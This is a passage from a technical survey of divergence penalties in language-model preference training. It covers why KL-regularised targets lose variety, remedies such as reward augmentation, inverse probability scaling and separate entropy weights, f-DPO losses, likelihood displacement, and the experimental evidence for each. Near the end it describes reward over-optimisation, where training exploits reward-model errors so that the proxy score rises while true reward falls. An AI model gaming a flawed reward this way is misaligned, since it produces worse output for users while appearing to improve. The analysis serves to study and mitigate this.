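Korbak and colleagues interpret G as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Suppose r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, G is then the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. With a smaller β, the same evidence is counted more than once. At β = 0.1, the probability is raised to the tenth power, as though ten independent judges had all found the text inoffensive. A text with a 99% chance of being inoffensive keeps 90% of its weight, while one with an 80% chance keeps only 11%.

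On this view, defining the target and approximating it are separate problems. A model can lose variety because it approximates a varied target badly, but even a good approximation will lack variety if the target is narrow.

### A forward KL penalty is not forward KL fitting

With a forward KL penalty, the optimal policy has a different form, π_ref(y)·β/(λ + β − r(y)). GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training with this penalty does not minimise forward KL to this new target, so we can't infer from the penalty that the policy will cover all of the target's peaks.

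Their proof compares how each objective responds to a small change in π(y). For the penalised reward, the rate of change is r(y) + βπ_ref(y)/π(y). For forward KL to some fixed target h, with a factor of −c in front, it is c·h(y)/π(y). The two must agree up to a constant k, because the probabilities always sum to 1. This requires

c·h(y) = βπ_ref(y) + π(y)(r(y) + k).

The right-hand side contains the policy itself unless every response has the same reward, so no fixed h satisfies the equation.

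Maximising reward with a forward KL penalty is equivalent to minimising the shortfall from the optimum, which is β times the average of v − 1 − log v under the reference policy, where v is the policy's probability for a response divided by the optimal policy's probability. This shortfall grows without limit as the policy's probability for a response that the reference model produces approaches zero, so the penalty discourages omissions. However, it weights them by the reference model's probabilities, whereas forward KL fitting would weight them by the target's. A good response that is rare under the reference model but common in the target therefore counts for little, even though training is supposed to promote such responses.

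### How the target becomes narrow

For a reverse KL penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues compare the optimal probabilities of two responses directly:

log[G(y₁)/G(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

They trace the loss of variety to the two terms on the right-hand side. The reward term can outweigh the other, and when it is zero, only the reference model's bias remains.

If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, their relative probability under the optimal policy depends only on β and the gap between their rewards. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as likely as the other. The optimal policy will therefore almost never produce the lower-reward response, even though a reader might barely notice the difference in quality.

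*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) applies the same formula to disagreement between people. If a share p of raters prefers y₁ to y₂, a Bradley–Terry reward model learns a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)). If the two responses have equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy favors y₁ over y₂ by odds of (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). At β = 0.1, the upper end of the range the paper gives as typical, a 55% majority becomes 88% of the model's responses, a 60% majority becomes 98%, and an 80% majority becomes 99.9999%.

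A forward KL penalty reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the odds are about 200 to 1, compared with 10^43 to 1 under reverse KL. In the example with the 80% majority and β = 0.1, the minority response keeps a probability of 3.5%, so it would appear about once in 30 samples instead of once in a million. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that both penalties produce narrow targets at low β, but of the two, only reverse KL makes the odds grow exponentially in 1/β.

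If the rewards are equal, the responses keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model. This holds at every β and under any strictly convex penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that it does not depend on exploration, since the policy would keep these odds even if training had found every correct answer.

A difference in reward can cancel a difference in reference probability. In one simulation, the lower-reward peak had a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 0.017, while the higher-reward peak had a reward of 1.0 and a reference probability of about 0.0026. The formula gives the two peaks equal probability when β equals the reward gap divided by the gap in log reference probability, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. As predicted, the trained policy mostly produced the lower-reward peak at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward peak at β = 0.10. Variety between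 these two peaks is greatest near β = 0.13, and another pair of responses would need a different value.

### Rewards that are only right or wrong

When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, as with most automatic checks, the success rate q determines the whole optimal policy for a prompt. If the reference model's success rate is p, correct answers have the density ratio q/p and wrong ones (1 − q)/(1 − p). The divergence and β matter only through the equation

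f'(q/p) − f'((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = 1/β,

which holds as long as q is below 1.

For a single prompt, therefore, replacing one smooth, strictly convex f with another changes only which value of β produces each policy. If p is 0.5, the optimal policy reaches a success rate of 0.9 at β = 0.455 under reverse KL, 0.225 under forward KL and 0.625 under chi-squared. All three policies are identical, with every correct answer 1.8 times as likely as under the reference model and every wrong answer a fifth as likely. As β falls, the policy approaches the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. Korbak and colleagues describe the same target for absolute requirements, such as never writing a curse word.

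Across prompts the choice of f does matter, because one value of β has to serve them all. The equation becomes

- q/(1 − q) = e^(1/β)·p/(1 − p) for reverse KL,
- q = p + p(1 − p)/β for chi-squared, up to a maximum of 1,
- q = p + q(1 − q)/β for forward KL.

The table shows the resulting success rates at β = 0.5.

| Reference success rate | Chi-squared | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
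| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The chi-squared penalty eliminates errors on prompts that the reference model already answers fairly well, but does little for hard ones. Forward KL helps much more on hard prompts but leaves some errors on easier ones. When β is below 1, the optimal success rate under forward KL is at least 1 − β, however rare correct answers were in the reference model, which explains the jump from 0.01 to 0.51. On the hardest prompts, training may produce too few correct answers to reach that rate.

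Comparing penalties at the same β also exaggerates how much they differ. For two prompts with reference success rates of 0.1 and 0.8, reverse KL at β = 0.5 gives an average success rate of 0.71. If we adjust β for chi-squared and forward KL to match that average, the success rates on the two prompts are 0.42 and 1.00 under chi-squared, 0.45 and 0.97 under reverse KL, and 0.50 and 0.92 under forward KL.

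These differences can affect how many problems a model solves within several attempts, but they don't change the mix of correct answers to any one problem.

### What a KL penalty does preserve

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the case of equal rewards on the language model Qwen2.5-3B. They prompted it for a random integer that is either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They repeated the training with several random seeds and KL weights from 0.001 to 0.03. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which was the more likely answer before training.

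The exact optimum explains only part of this result. It keeps the original odds between 1s and 2s, so every run should have ended with the same mixture. Yet some runs ended on 1 and others on 2, so the course of training must also have affected the outcome.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) show how this can happen in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They trained a one-layer transformer to write paths between points in a network of 100 nodes, with a reward of 1 for a valid path. Without a KL penalty, any mixture of valid paths earns the full reward, so the objective does not keep their proportions from drifting. Each update reinforces whichever valid paths the model sampled. They prove that, on average, the policy never moves closer to an even choice among valid next steps, even after it stops making mistakes. In their experiment, the model eventually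 wrote only one path for each pair of endpoints, and its accuracy on new pairs fell as variety disappeared.

With a KL penalty, the model kept writing many different paths, but it no longer reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. A larger penalty weight gave more variety and lower accuracy. The penalty pulls the proportions back towards those of the reference model. At a weight of 0.001 the pull is weak, which probably explains why most runs in the experiment with 1s and 2s drifted so far.

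Image generators show a similar pattern. In *GARDO* (2025), training without a KL penalty produced high rewards but poor diversity and poor scores on quality measures outside the reward. Adding the penalty reduced these problems but lowered the training reward by more than 10 points for the same amount of computation.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that a KL penalty rules out collapse altogether because the optimal policy gives every response a probability above zero. The premise is correct, but a user will almost certainly never see a response whose probability is one in 10^43.

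The evidence that a KL penalty preserves variety is consistent with GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis. Removing the penalty reduces variety further, both at the optimum and during training. But GX-Chen and colleagues use a higher standard, which requires every high-reward response to have a high probability. The optimum of the usual objective rarely meets this standard, whether the KL is forward or reverse.

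### Raising the reward of rare good responses

If the target is too narrow, one option is to change the rewards that define it. GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode-anchored reward augmentation, or MARA. It requires a threshold τ for what counts as a good response, and an anchor z, which is the good response with the highest reference probability. The new reward is

r̄(y) = r(z) + β[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)] if r(y) ≥ τ,

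and r(y) otherwise. In practice, the algorithm picks the anchor from each batch of samples.

In the earlier example, one of two correct proofs is nine times as common as the other, and β = 0.1. The common proof is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. The rarer proof gets a bonus of 0.1 × log 9, or 0.22, which makes the two equally likely at the optimum. With a reverse KL penalty, every response above the threshold has the same probability at the optimum, and the relative odds of responses below it do not change.

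In the experiment with 1s and 2s, many runs with this reward produced both numbers about equally often and still got the format right. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on everyday chat prompts, scored by a reward model, and counted how many of ten responses to a prompt were functionally distinct. The average was 4.6 with augmented rewards and a forward KL penalty, 4.1 with augmented rewards and a reverse KL penalty, and 3.9 with a similar algorithm without augmentation. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only the forward KL result stands out, and a measure based on the meaning of the responses showed no gain. Ordinary training had barely reduced the count from its original 4.0, so there was little lost variety to recover. Scores from a separate reward model improved from 1.28 without augmentation to 1.45 and 1.60 with it.

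On two molecule-design tasks, augmentation produced 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules than the established REINVENT algorithm. At two other settings of the reward's weight, neither method was consistently better.

The method has two weaknesses in principle. First, it gives equal probability to every good text rather than to every good idea, so a proof with a thousand possible wordings gets a thousand times the probability of a proof with one. Second, the reference model no longer restrains the policy above the threshold. If an error in the reward model puts a strange text above the threshold, that text gets a larger bonus the less likely the reference model was to write it. The method is therefore safer with a reliable automatic check than with a learned reward.

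### Dividing the reward by how common an answer is

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study how the policy changes during training rather than where it ends up. Their outcomes are final answers, regardless of the text that leads to them. When a softmax policy follows the exact gradient of expected reward, the score (logit) behind an outcome's probability p_i rises at the rate p_i·a_i, where a_i is its reward minus the current average. If two outcomes have the same above-average reward, the more common one's logit rises faster, so it becomes even more common relative to the other.

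A KL penalty adds its own term to the gradient, and the penalised objective has a single optimum, at which every outcome the reference model can produce keeps a nonzero probability. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that collapse is inevitable under expected reward, whatever the regularisation.

Inverse probability scaling, the proposed remedy, divides each outcome's reward r_i by its current probability p_i, which is treated as a constant when computing the gradient. The outcome's logit then changes at the rate r_i − p_i·Σr, which is zero when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. This rate is also the gradient of Σ r_i log p_i, so with exact probabilities the method uses forward KL to fit the model to a target proportional to the reward. Adding a forward KL penalty to the reward objective does not do this.

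The practical version builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. This version estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in the group and divides the reward by that estimate. If 12 of 16 answers are "1" and 4 are "2", and all are correct, the scaled rewards are 1.33 and 4. A lower limit on the estimated probability prevents a single rare answer from dominating the update.

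Sinha and colleagues tested the method on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, using puzzles with a known, finite set of valid answers. They kept a KL penalty in every run and measured what share of the valid answers the trained model produced over many samples.

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit experimental data | 16% | 44% |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
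| Logical formulas that fit observations | 10% | 61% |

These gains are much larger than those in the chat experiment with augmented rewards, but the puzzles suit the method unusually well because a program can check whether two answers are the same. The results also depend on settings such as group size. On the causal graphs, with the same lower limit of 0.2, the share was 44% for groups of 16, 26% for groups of 32 and 42% for groups of 64.

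For open-ended text, nearly every response in a group is unique, so the frequencies carry no information. In *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to continuous outcomes by dividing the reward by the local density of similar outcomes in the group. When they trained a language model to write prompts for an image generator, both the prompts and the images became more varied.

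Inverse probability scaling also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding one point to every reward does not change the optimum under an f-divergence penalty, but it does change a target proportional to reward, and it gives wrong answers some probability. Scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model have no natural zero, so the method suits automatic checks better.

### Separate weights for the two parts of KL

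Slocum and colleagues leave the rewards alone and change the penalty. Reverse KL is the cross-entropy between the policy and the reference model, minus the policy's own entropy. The cross-entropy part penalises text that the reference model finds unlikely, while the entropy part rewards variety. The usual objective gives both the same weight, β. Slocum and colleagues give entropy its own weight, α, and maximise

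E_π[r] + αH(π) − βH(π, π_ref),

where H(π) is the entropy and H(π, π_ref) = −E_π[log π_ref] is the cross-entropy. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref^(β/α)·exp(r/α). GX-Chen and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for a KL penalty with an added entropy bonus.

Setting α above β weakens both causes of a narrow target. If α is twice β, two equally good proofs with reference odds of nine to one end up with odds of three to one. If an 80% majority prefers one of two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, then with β = 0.1 the preferred response makes up 99.9% of outputs at α = 0.2 and 80% at α = 1. Raising β while keeping α equal to it would also reduce the majority's advantage, but would leave the odds between the two proofs at nine to one.

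The formula from Slocum and colleagues suggests that outputs lose variety because the entropy term in the KL penalty has too little weight relative to the reward. They attribute the loss to the penalty itself, but dropping the penalty would set that weight to zero.

The new optimum is the usual one with its probabilities raised to the power β/α and rescaled, so the ratio α/β works like a sampling temperature for whole responses. Ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities for each word separately, and small errors accumulate into nonsense. In a story-writing example, a model trained with DPO (direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model) produced strings of non-words at a temperature of 1.4. A model trained with α/β = 2 gained similar variety with far less damage.

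Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on human preference pairs at several values of α. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three variety measures. On all nine pairs, the separate weights gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher temperature, and on six pairs they also beat sampling methods that cut off unlikely words.

In mathematics, the benefit depended on problem difficulty. The method solved 10% more of the hardest problems in a set of grade-school questions than DPO did, and 4% more than DPO with a higher temperature, when each had 128 attempts per problem. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, since concentrating on the most likely solution works well when that solution is usually right.

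Very high values of α reduced quality, and the best results came from values between β and 1, short of fully proportional representation. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the data may be one reason. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in one of their datasets, and much of this may be random error rather than real differences in taste. A policy that amplifies the majority view filters out some of the error that a proportional policy would reproduce.

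## Learning directly from preference pairs under different divergences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces both the reward model and reinforcement learning with one round of supervised training on the preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, derived the method for the reverse KL penalty. Later the same year, Wang and colleagues generalised it to other divergences and called the result f-DPO. Trying a different divergence in f-DPO only requires changing one function in the loss. However, training with this loss doesn't always have the same effect as applying the penalty directly.

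### From the optimal policy to a loss

As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lays it out, the derivation starts from the optimal policy for a given reward and then works backwards to the reward for which a given policy would be best. Rearranging the reverse KL solution gives

r(y) = β log u(y) + β log Z.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the β log Z terms cancel and nobody has to compute Z. Let u_w and u_l be the density ratios of the preferred and the rejected response. The recorded choice then has probability σ(β log u_w − β log u_l), and DPO minimises

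−log σ(β log u_w − β log u_l),

averaged over the pairs. Each update needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to two stored responses, so training generates no text.

For other divergences, substituting r = βf'(u) + λ in the same way gives the f-DPO loss,

−log σ(m), with m = β[f'(u_w) − f'(u_l)].

The margin m is the reward difference that the policy implies.

| Penalty | Margin divided by β |
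|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | log u_w − log u_l |
| Forward KL | 1/u_l − 1/u_w |
| α-divergence | (u_l^(−α) − u_w^(−α))/α |
| JS | ½ log[u_w(1 + u_l)/(u_l(1 + u_w))] |

These formulas lead to very different policies from the same data. Suppose 73% of people prefer one response to another, which corresponds to a margin of 1, and β = 0.1. Under reverse KL, u_w must be about 22,000 (e^10) times u_l. Under forward KL, if the preferred response keeps its reference probability, the rejected one only has to fall to 1/11 of its reference probability.

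### When the constant cancels

The equation r = βf'(u) + λ holds only for responses that have positive probability under the optimal policy. For a response with zero probability, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for a constrained optimum give r = βf'(u) + λ − a(y), where a(y) ≥ 0. The term a(y) varies from response to response, so it does not cancel within a pair.

Wang and colleagues prove that a(y) is zero for every response if the reference model gives each one positive probability, f' is invertible, and 0 lies outside the domain of f'. The functions log u and −1/u are undefined at u = 0, so no response can have u = 0 at the optimum. Reverse KL, forward KL, JS and the α-divergences between the two KLs all meet these conditions.

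Plain chi-squared fails because f'(u) = u − 1 has a finite value, −1, at zero. In the earlier example with three responses and β = 0.5, the optimal chi-squared policy never gives the worst response and gives the middle one 1.6 times as often as the reference model does. The formula then implies a reward gap of 0.5 × (0.6 + 1) = 0.8 between them, but the true gap is 1. People would prefer the middle response 73% of the time, while the optimal policy implies 69%, so the policy that best fits the pairs is not the optimal one. With β above 0.6, every response would keep a positive probability and the constant would cancel, but someone training on pairs can't check this in advance because they don't know the rewards.

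Total variation fails more completely because its f' takes only two values, −½ below u = 1 and ½ above it, so the margin can only be −β, 0 or β. Small changes to the policy almost never change the loss, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't improve the policy.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) show that if f' has a limit at zero, the constant cancels for every possible reward exactly when that limit is −∞. Huang and colleagues' chi-squared penalty with an added KL term meets this condition.

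Pipano and colleagues also show that f need not be convex. If an optimum gives two responses positive probability, moving a little probability from one to the other can't improve the objective, so r − βf'(u) must be equal for both, whether or not f is convex. They try f(u) = ½(log u)², which stops being convex above u = e, and call the resulting method SquaredPO.

### How one pair changes the policy

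The gradient shows what the choice of f does during training. By the chain rule, ∇f'(u) = f''(u)∇u, and since the reference model is fixed, ∇u = u∇log π. One step of gradient descent on a single pair therefore moves the parameters in the direction

βσ(−m)[w(u_w)∇log π(y_w) − w(u_l)∇log π(y_l)], with w(u) = u·f''(u).

The factor σ(−m) is the probability the policy assigns to the wrong choice. It starts at ½ and shrinks as the policy learns the pair. The weights w(u_w) and w(u_l) set how strongly the step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. They come from the same function, u·f''(u), that determines how steeply the optimal policy responds to reward.

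Under reverse KL, both weights are always 1. Under forward KL, the weight is 1/u, so it is 0.1 for a preferred response that is ten times likelier than under the reference model (u = 10) and 10 for a rejected response that is ten times less likely (u = 0.1). The α-divergences lie in between, with weights of 0.32 and 3.2 for the same two responses at α = 0.5. The JS weight, 1/(2(1 + u)), is 0.25 at u = 1 and falls to 0.045 for the preferred response, but it never exceeds 0.5, however rare the rejected response becomes.

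Under forward KL and JS, training therefore soon stops promoting good responses. The margin gained by raising the preferred response above its reference probability is also limited, to at most β under forward KL and 0.35β under JS. To fit a strong preference, the policy has to lower the rejected response's probability.

Forward KL can push very strongly on rare rejected responses, but the factor σ(−m) shrinks as the margin m grows, which limits the push. With β = 0.1 and the preferred response at its reference probability, the total push on the rejected response starts at 0.05. It peaks at 0.30 when that response is about 13 times rarer than at the start, then falls to 0.0005 when it is 100 times rarer. The push stays large only if the preferred response has also become rare. If both are 100 times rarer, the margin is zero and the push on each is 5, a hundred times its starting value.

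### Ratios over hundreds of tokens

The density ratio u of a response is the product of the ratios of its tokens (words or word fragments), so extreme values are common. If each token of a 200-token response becomes 5% less likely, u is about 0.000035. If each becomes 20% less likely, u is about 4 × 10^−20.

Reverse KL uses the logarithms of these numbers, −10 and −45, which cause no numerical problems. Forward KL uses 1/u, which is 29,000 in the first case and 2 × 10^19 in the second. With 400 tokens and a 20% decrease per token, 1/u exceeds the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold.

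Well before that point, the smooth weighting becomes almost all-or-nothing. If the rejected response is rarer, the margin is enormous and the pair has no further effect. If the preferred response is rarer, the pair's gradient can outweigh the rest of the batch unless the training code limits it. SquaredPO has the same problem because its f' is log u divided by u. Pipano and colleagues had to cap the logarithm of 1/u at 50 to stop the division from overflowing.

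JS avoids the problem. When u is small for both responses, log(2u/(1 + u)) is close to log u + log 2, and the log 2 cancels within the pair. With the doubled JS formula that Wang and colleagues use, the loss is then almost exactly the DPO loss. If training makes both responses much rarer, as DPO often does, there is little reason to expect the two methods to behave differently.

### Why both responses can become less likely

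DPO's loss depends only on how the preferred response's density ratio compares with the rejected one's. Ratios of 10 for the preferred response and 0.1 for the rejected one give the same loss as 0.01 and 0.0001, although in the second case the preferred response has become a hundred times less likely than under the reference model. Researchers call a fall in both probabilities likelihood displacement. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation for its open-source training tool notes that DPO typically widens the gap by making rejected responses less likely rather than preferred ones more likely.

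Forward KL makes this problem worse, even though the divergence itself heavily penalizes dropping text that the reference model often produces. When the policy-to-reference probability ratios are 10 for the preferred response and 0.1 for the rejected one, the margin is 9.9β. When they are 0.01 and 0.0001, it is 9,900β, so the loss is lower when both responses have become rare. This can happen because the loss never computes the divergence. It uses only f' at these two ratios and relies on the pairs in the dataset to constrain everything else.

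Pipano and colleagues prove that applying the penalty only to responses in the dataset leads to the same f-DPO loss as applying it to all responses. But the best policies under the restricted penalty can be very different. They may give some unseen responses no probability and move a large share of the total probability to others.

From this they derive the rule that f should reach its minimum at u = 1 or above. The function u log u breaks this rule because its minimum is at u = 1/e, or about 0.37. With this function, the best policy under their restricted objective gives every dataset response at most 37% of its reference probability if some unseen response has at least as high a reward as those in the dataset.

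But the rule can't tell a good loss from a bad one. Subtracting (u − 1) from u log u moves the minimum to exactly 1 and changes f' only by a constant, which cancels within each pair. The new function satisfies the rule and gives the ordinary DPO loss. If SquaredPO resists displacement, the reason must be the shape of its gradient. Its weight is (1 − log u)/u, which grows quickly as a preferred response becomes rare and pushes it back up. (It also turns negative above u = e, so training pulls a preferred response down again once it is about 2.7 times likelier than before.)

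Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion about the original DPO in *Generalized Preference Optimization*. Close to the reference model, the part of the DPO loss that restrains the policy is proportional to the average of (log u_w − log u_l)² over the dataset. A KL penalty instead averages log u over the policy's own responses. The squared difference is zero whenever u_w and u_l are equal, even if both have fallen nearly to zero, and its average does not include responses outside the dataset.

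Tang and colleagues also test replacing −log σ, the function that turns the margin into a loss, with alternatives such as a squared or a hinge loss, while keeping reverse KL. The logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it drives the margin towards infinity on pairs that a model can separate perfectly. A squared loss instead penalises margins that are too large. In their experiments the variants gave similar trade-offs between regularisation and performance once each had its own β.

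### The first experiments

Wang and colleagues began with a sentiment task based on IMDB film reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large and used an existing sentiment classifier, SiEBERT, as the true reward. They also ran proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with four penalty weights and two ways of applying each penalty. f-DPO reached higher reward than PPO at a given divergence, even though PPO trained on the true reward. PPO was unstable with some of the penalties, so this result is better evidence about training methods than about divergences. Among the f-DPO runs, all at β = 0.1, reverse KL had the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest, with JS between them.

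The better-known results come from the dialogue model mentioned earlier, a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia trained on human choices between chatbot answers in the Anthropic HH dataset.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 |
| JS | 66.80% | 12.31 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 |

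Accuracy in DPO experiments usually means the share of test pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implied reward. Because f' is increasing, this condition is equivalent to u_w > u_l under every penalty, so the accuracy column can be compared across rows. Accuracy does not measure the quality of the text the model generates.

Wang and colleagues read the table as showing a trade-off between alignment and variety. The table has no error bars, but every accuracy in it is a whole number of 256ths, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs and a standard error of about three percentage points. If so, reverse KL classified only one more pair correctly than JS, and the dip at α = 0.3, which breaks the expected steady decline, amounts to five pairs. Forward KL classified 139 pairs correctly, and chance could explain the difference from the 128 expected from guessing. Only the gap between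 reverse and forward KL is clearly larger than the test set noise, and it still comes from one small model.

The forward KL model's variety is also less impressive if the model hardly learned the preferences, since a reference model is usually more varied than a tuned one. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.4 increased the reverse KL model's distinct-2 from 0.06 to 0.66, a far larger change than any switch of penalty produced at a fixed temperature. It would be more useful to compare forward KL with reverse KL at a higher temperature, with text quality held equal. JS did not consistently increase variety. At a temperature of 1.4, its self-BLEU and distinct-2 were both slightly worse than those of reverse KL.

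In a separate test on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with GPT-4 as the judge, JS beat both reverse KL and the α-divergence, which did slightly better than forward KL. Reverse KL's higher accuracy therefore did not lead to better written answers. The models were weak, though, and in one example that Wang and colleagues print, the winning answer on molecular biology repeats the same sentence about ribosomes three times.

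### Does a smaller divergence keep the model calibrated?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Expected calibration error is the average gap, so a model that is always 80% confident and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.2. Wang and colleagues prove that an f-divergence limits how much fine-tuning can increase this error. For KL the increase is at most

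2√(2·KL),

averaged over prompts, and for JS it is at most 4√(2·JS). The proof bounds the change in error by four times the total variation between the two policies, then bounds total variation by the divergence.

The theorem's general idea is correct, but its bounds are rarely informative for a trained language model. Calibration error can't exceed 1, so the KL bound is useful only when the KL divergence is below 0.125 nats, and alignment runs often reach several nats. The JS bound is useful only when the JS divergence is below about 0.03.

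To test the idea, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia on Anthropic HH at β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 and measured the calibration of each model's predictions about which of two responses people had preferred. Calibration error grew during training, but it grew more slowly with a larger β under every penalty. This agrees with the theorem's general implication that staying close to a calibrated model helps preserve calibration. The experiment doesn't test the bound itself, which concerns the probabilities of whole responses rather than a choice between two. It also doesn't show that any divergence preserves calibration better than the others at equal quality.

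### Replications and extensions

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) ran the closest replication in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*. They again trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic HH, using the same β, learning rate and batch size for every method. They then asked GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset and with the fine-tuned starting model's answers. For chi-squared, they followed Huang and colleagues' version, which includes the KL term.

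| Model | Beats preferred answers | Beats starting model | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.5% | – | 3.508 |
| Forward KL | 34.5% | 55.5% | 3.354 |
| α = 0.1 | 47.5% | 64.0% | 3.125 |
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.801 |
| JS | 52.0% | 70.0% | 2.723 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | 53.5% | 72.0% | 2.369 |

The entropies are on a different scale from those of Wang and colleagues, so they can only be compared within the table. The model trained with forward KL again keeps most of the starting model's variety and learns little. The α-divergence again falls between forward and reverse KL, although Kim and colleagues chose α = 0.1 because it had the best win rate of four values.

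This time JS gave slightly less entropy than reverse KL, instead of slightly more. All the win rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit 200 test prompts and a standard error of about 3.5 points. Across both studies, JS and reverse KL are hard to tell apart, as the algebra for rare responses suggests. The lead of chi-squared plus KL is also uncertain. On a summarisation task with the larger model GPT-J, chi-squared plus KL beat the preferred summaries 46% of the time, against 47% for DPO.

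The divergences were compared at the same β, so it is unclear how much of forward KL's failure is due to the divergence itself. Forward KL may simply have constrained the model more strongly at that β. Runs at several smaller values of β would show whether forward KL can match DPO's quality and keep some of its extra variety.

Kim and colleagues obtained a larger improvement without changing the divergence. Like Tang and colleagues, they replaced the logistic loss. Their loss changes how much each pair counts but leaves the optimal policy the same. With reverse KL, the trained model beat the preferred answers 57% of the time and had an entropy of 3.010, better than DPO on both measures. The new loss also raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.5% under forward KL and from 52% to 55% under JS.

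*DPO Kernels* (2025) tests more alternatives, including Hellinger, Rényi and Wasserstein. It reports smooth training curves for JS and Wasserstein and oscillating ones for Rényi and Bhattacharyya, though a smooth curve is weak evidence of a better model. Rényi and Wasserstein are not f-divergences, so the f-DPO derivation does not cover them. The options available in practice have changed little since 2023. Hugging Face uses reverse KL by default, and users can switch to forward KL, JS or α-divergences with one setting.

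Pipano and colleagues provide the best-measured comparison, though on a single main task. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of Reddit summaries, once with SquaredPO and once with DPO, and GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with the original model's. The margins of error are about one point.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
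| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

Repeated training badly degrades DPO but not SquaredPO. Displacement is also more persistent under DPO. Among preferred responses that had become less likely after the first pass, 99.6% kept losing likelihood in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. With the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B and another dataset, the figures were 35.6% and 1.6%.

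However, SquaredPO never did much better than the model it started from, and after one pass DPO was at least as good. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, their length-adjusted win rates after one pass were 29.2% for SquaredPO and 29.6% for DPO. Both methods also used a β of 0.01, which complicates the comparison. If the preferred response stays at its reference probability, SquaredPO reaches a margin of 1 when the rejected response becomes about 30 times less likely, while DPO needs it to become e^100 times less likely. SquaredPO therefore stops much closer to the reference model, and DPO with a larger β might have been just as stable.

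## How well each penalty guards against errors in the reward

Over-optimisation usually follows a period of real improvement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that the training reward grew with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, while the "gold" reward rose and then fell.

Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to gaps in the preference data. Labellers judge responses that the reference model tends to write, so the reward model has to extrapolate to any others. Training then favours the responses with the highest scores, which include the worst overestimates. More labels of the same kind help only slowly, because they seldom cover the responses that the policy drifts towards. Labels on the policy's own responses help much more, but they are expensive to collect during training.

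Under a reverse KL penalty, as 1/β increases, expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and true reward over the policy's current responses, so it starts to fall when that covariance turns negative. At the start, these are the reference model's responses, and the covariance is positive for any sensible reward model. Later, the policy produces mostly high-scoring text, and the remaining differences in score may be mostly error. The covariance is then negative if higher-scoring responses tend to have lower true reward.

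### What a divergence can bound

Let r̂ be the reward model's score, r the true reward, and e = r̂ − r the error. Training gains true reward only to the extent that the score rises by more than the average error does. Because the density ratio u averages 1 under the reference policy, the change in average error is

E_π[e] − E_{π_ref}[e] = E_{π_ref}[(u − 1)(e − E_{π_ref}[e])].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

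s·√(2χ²),

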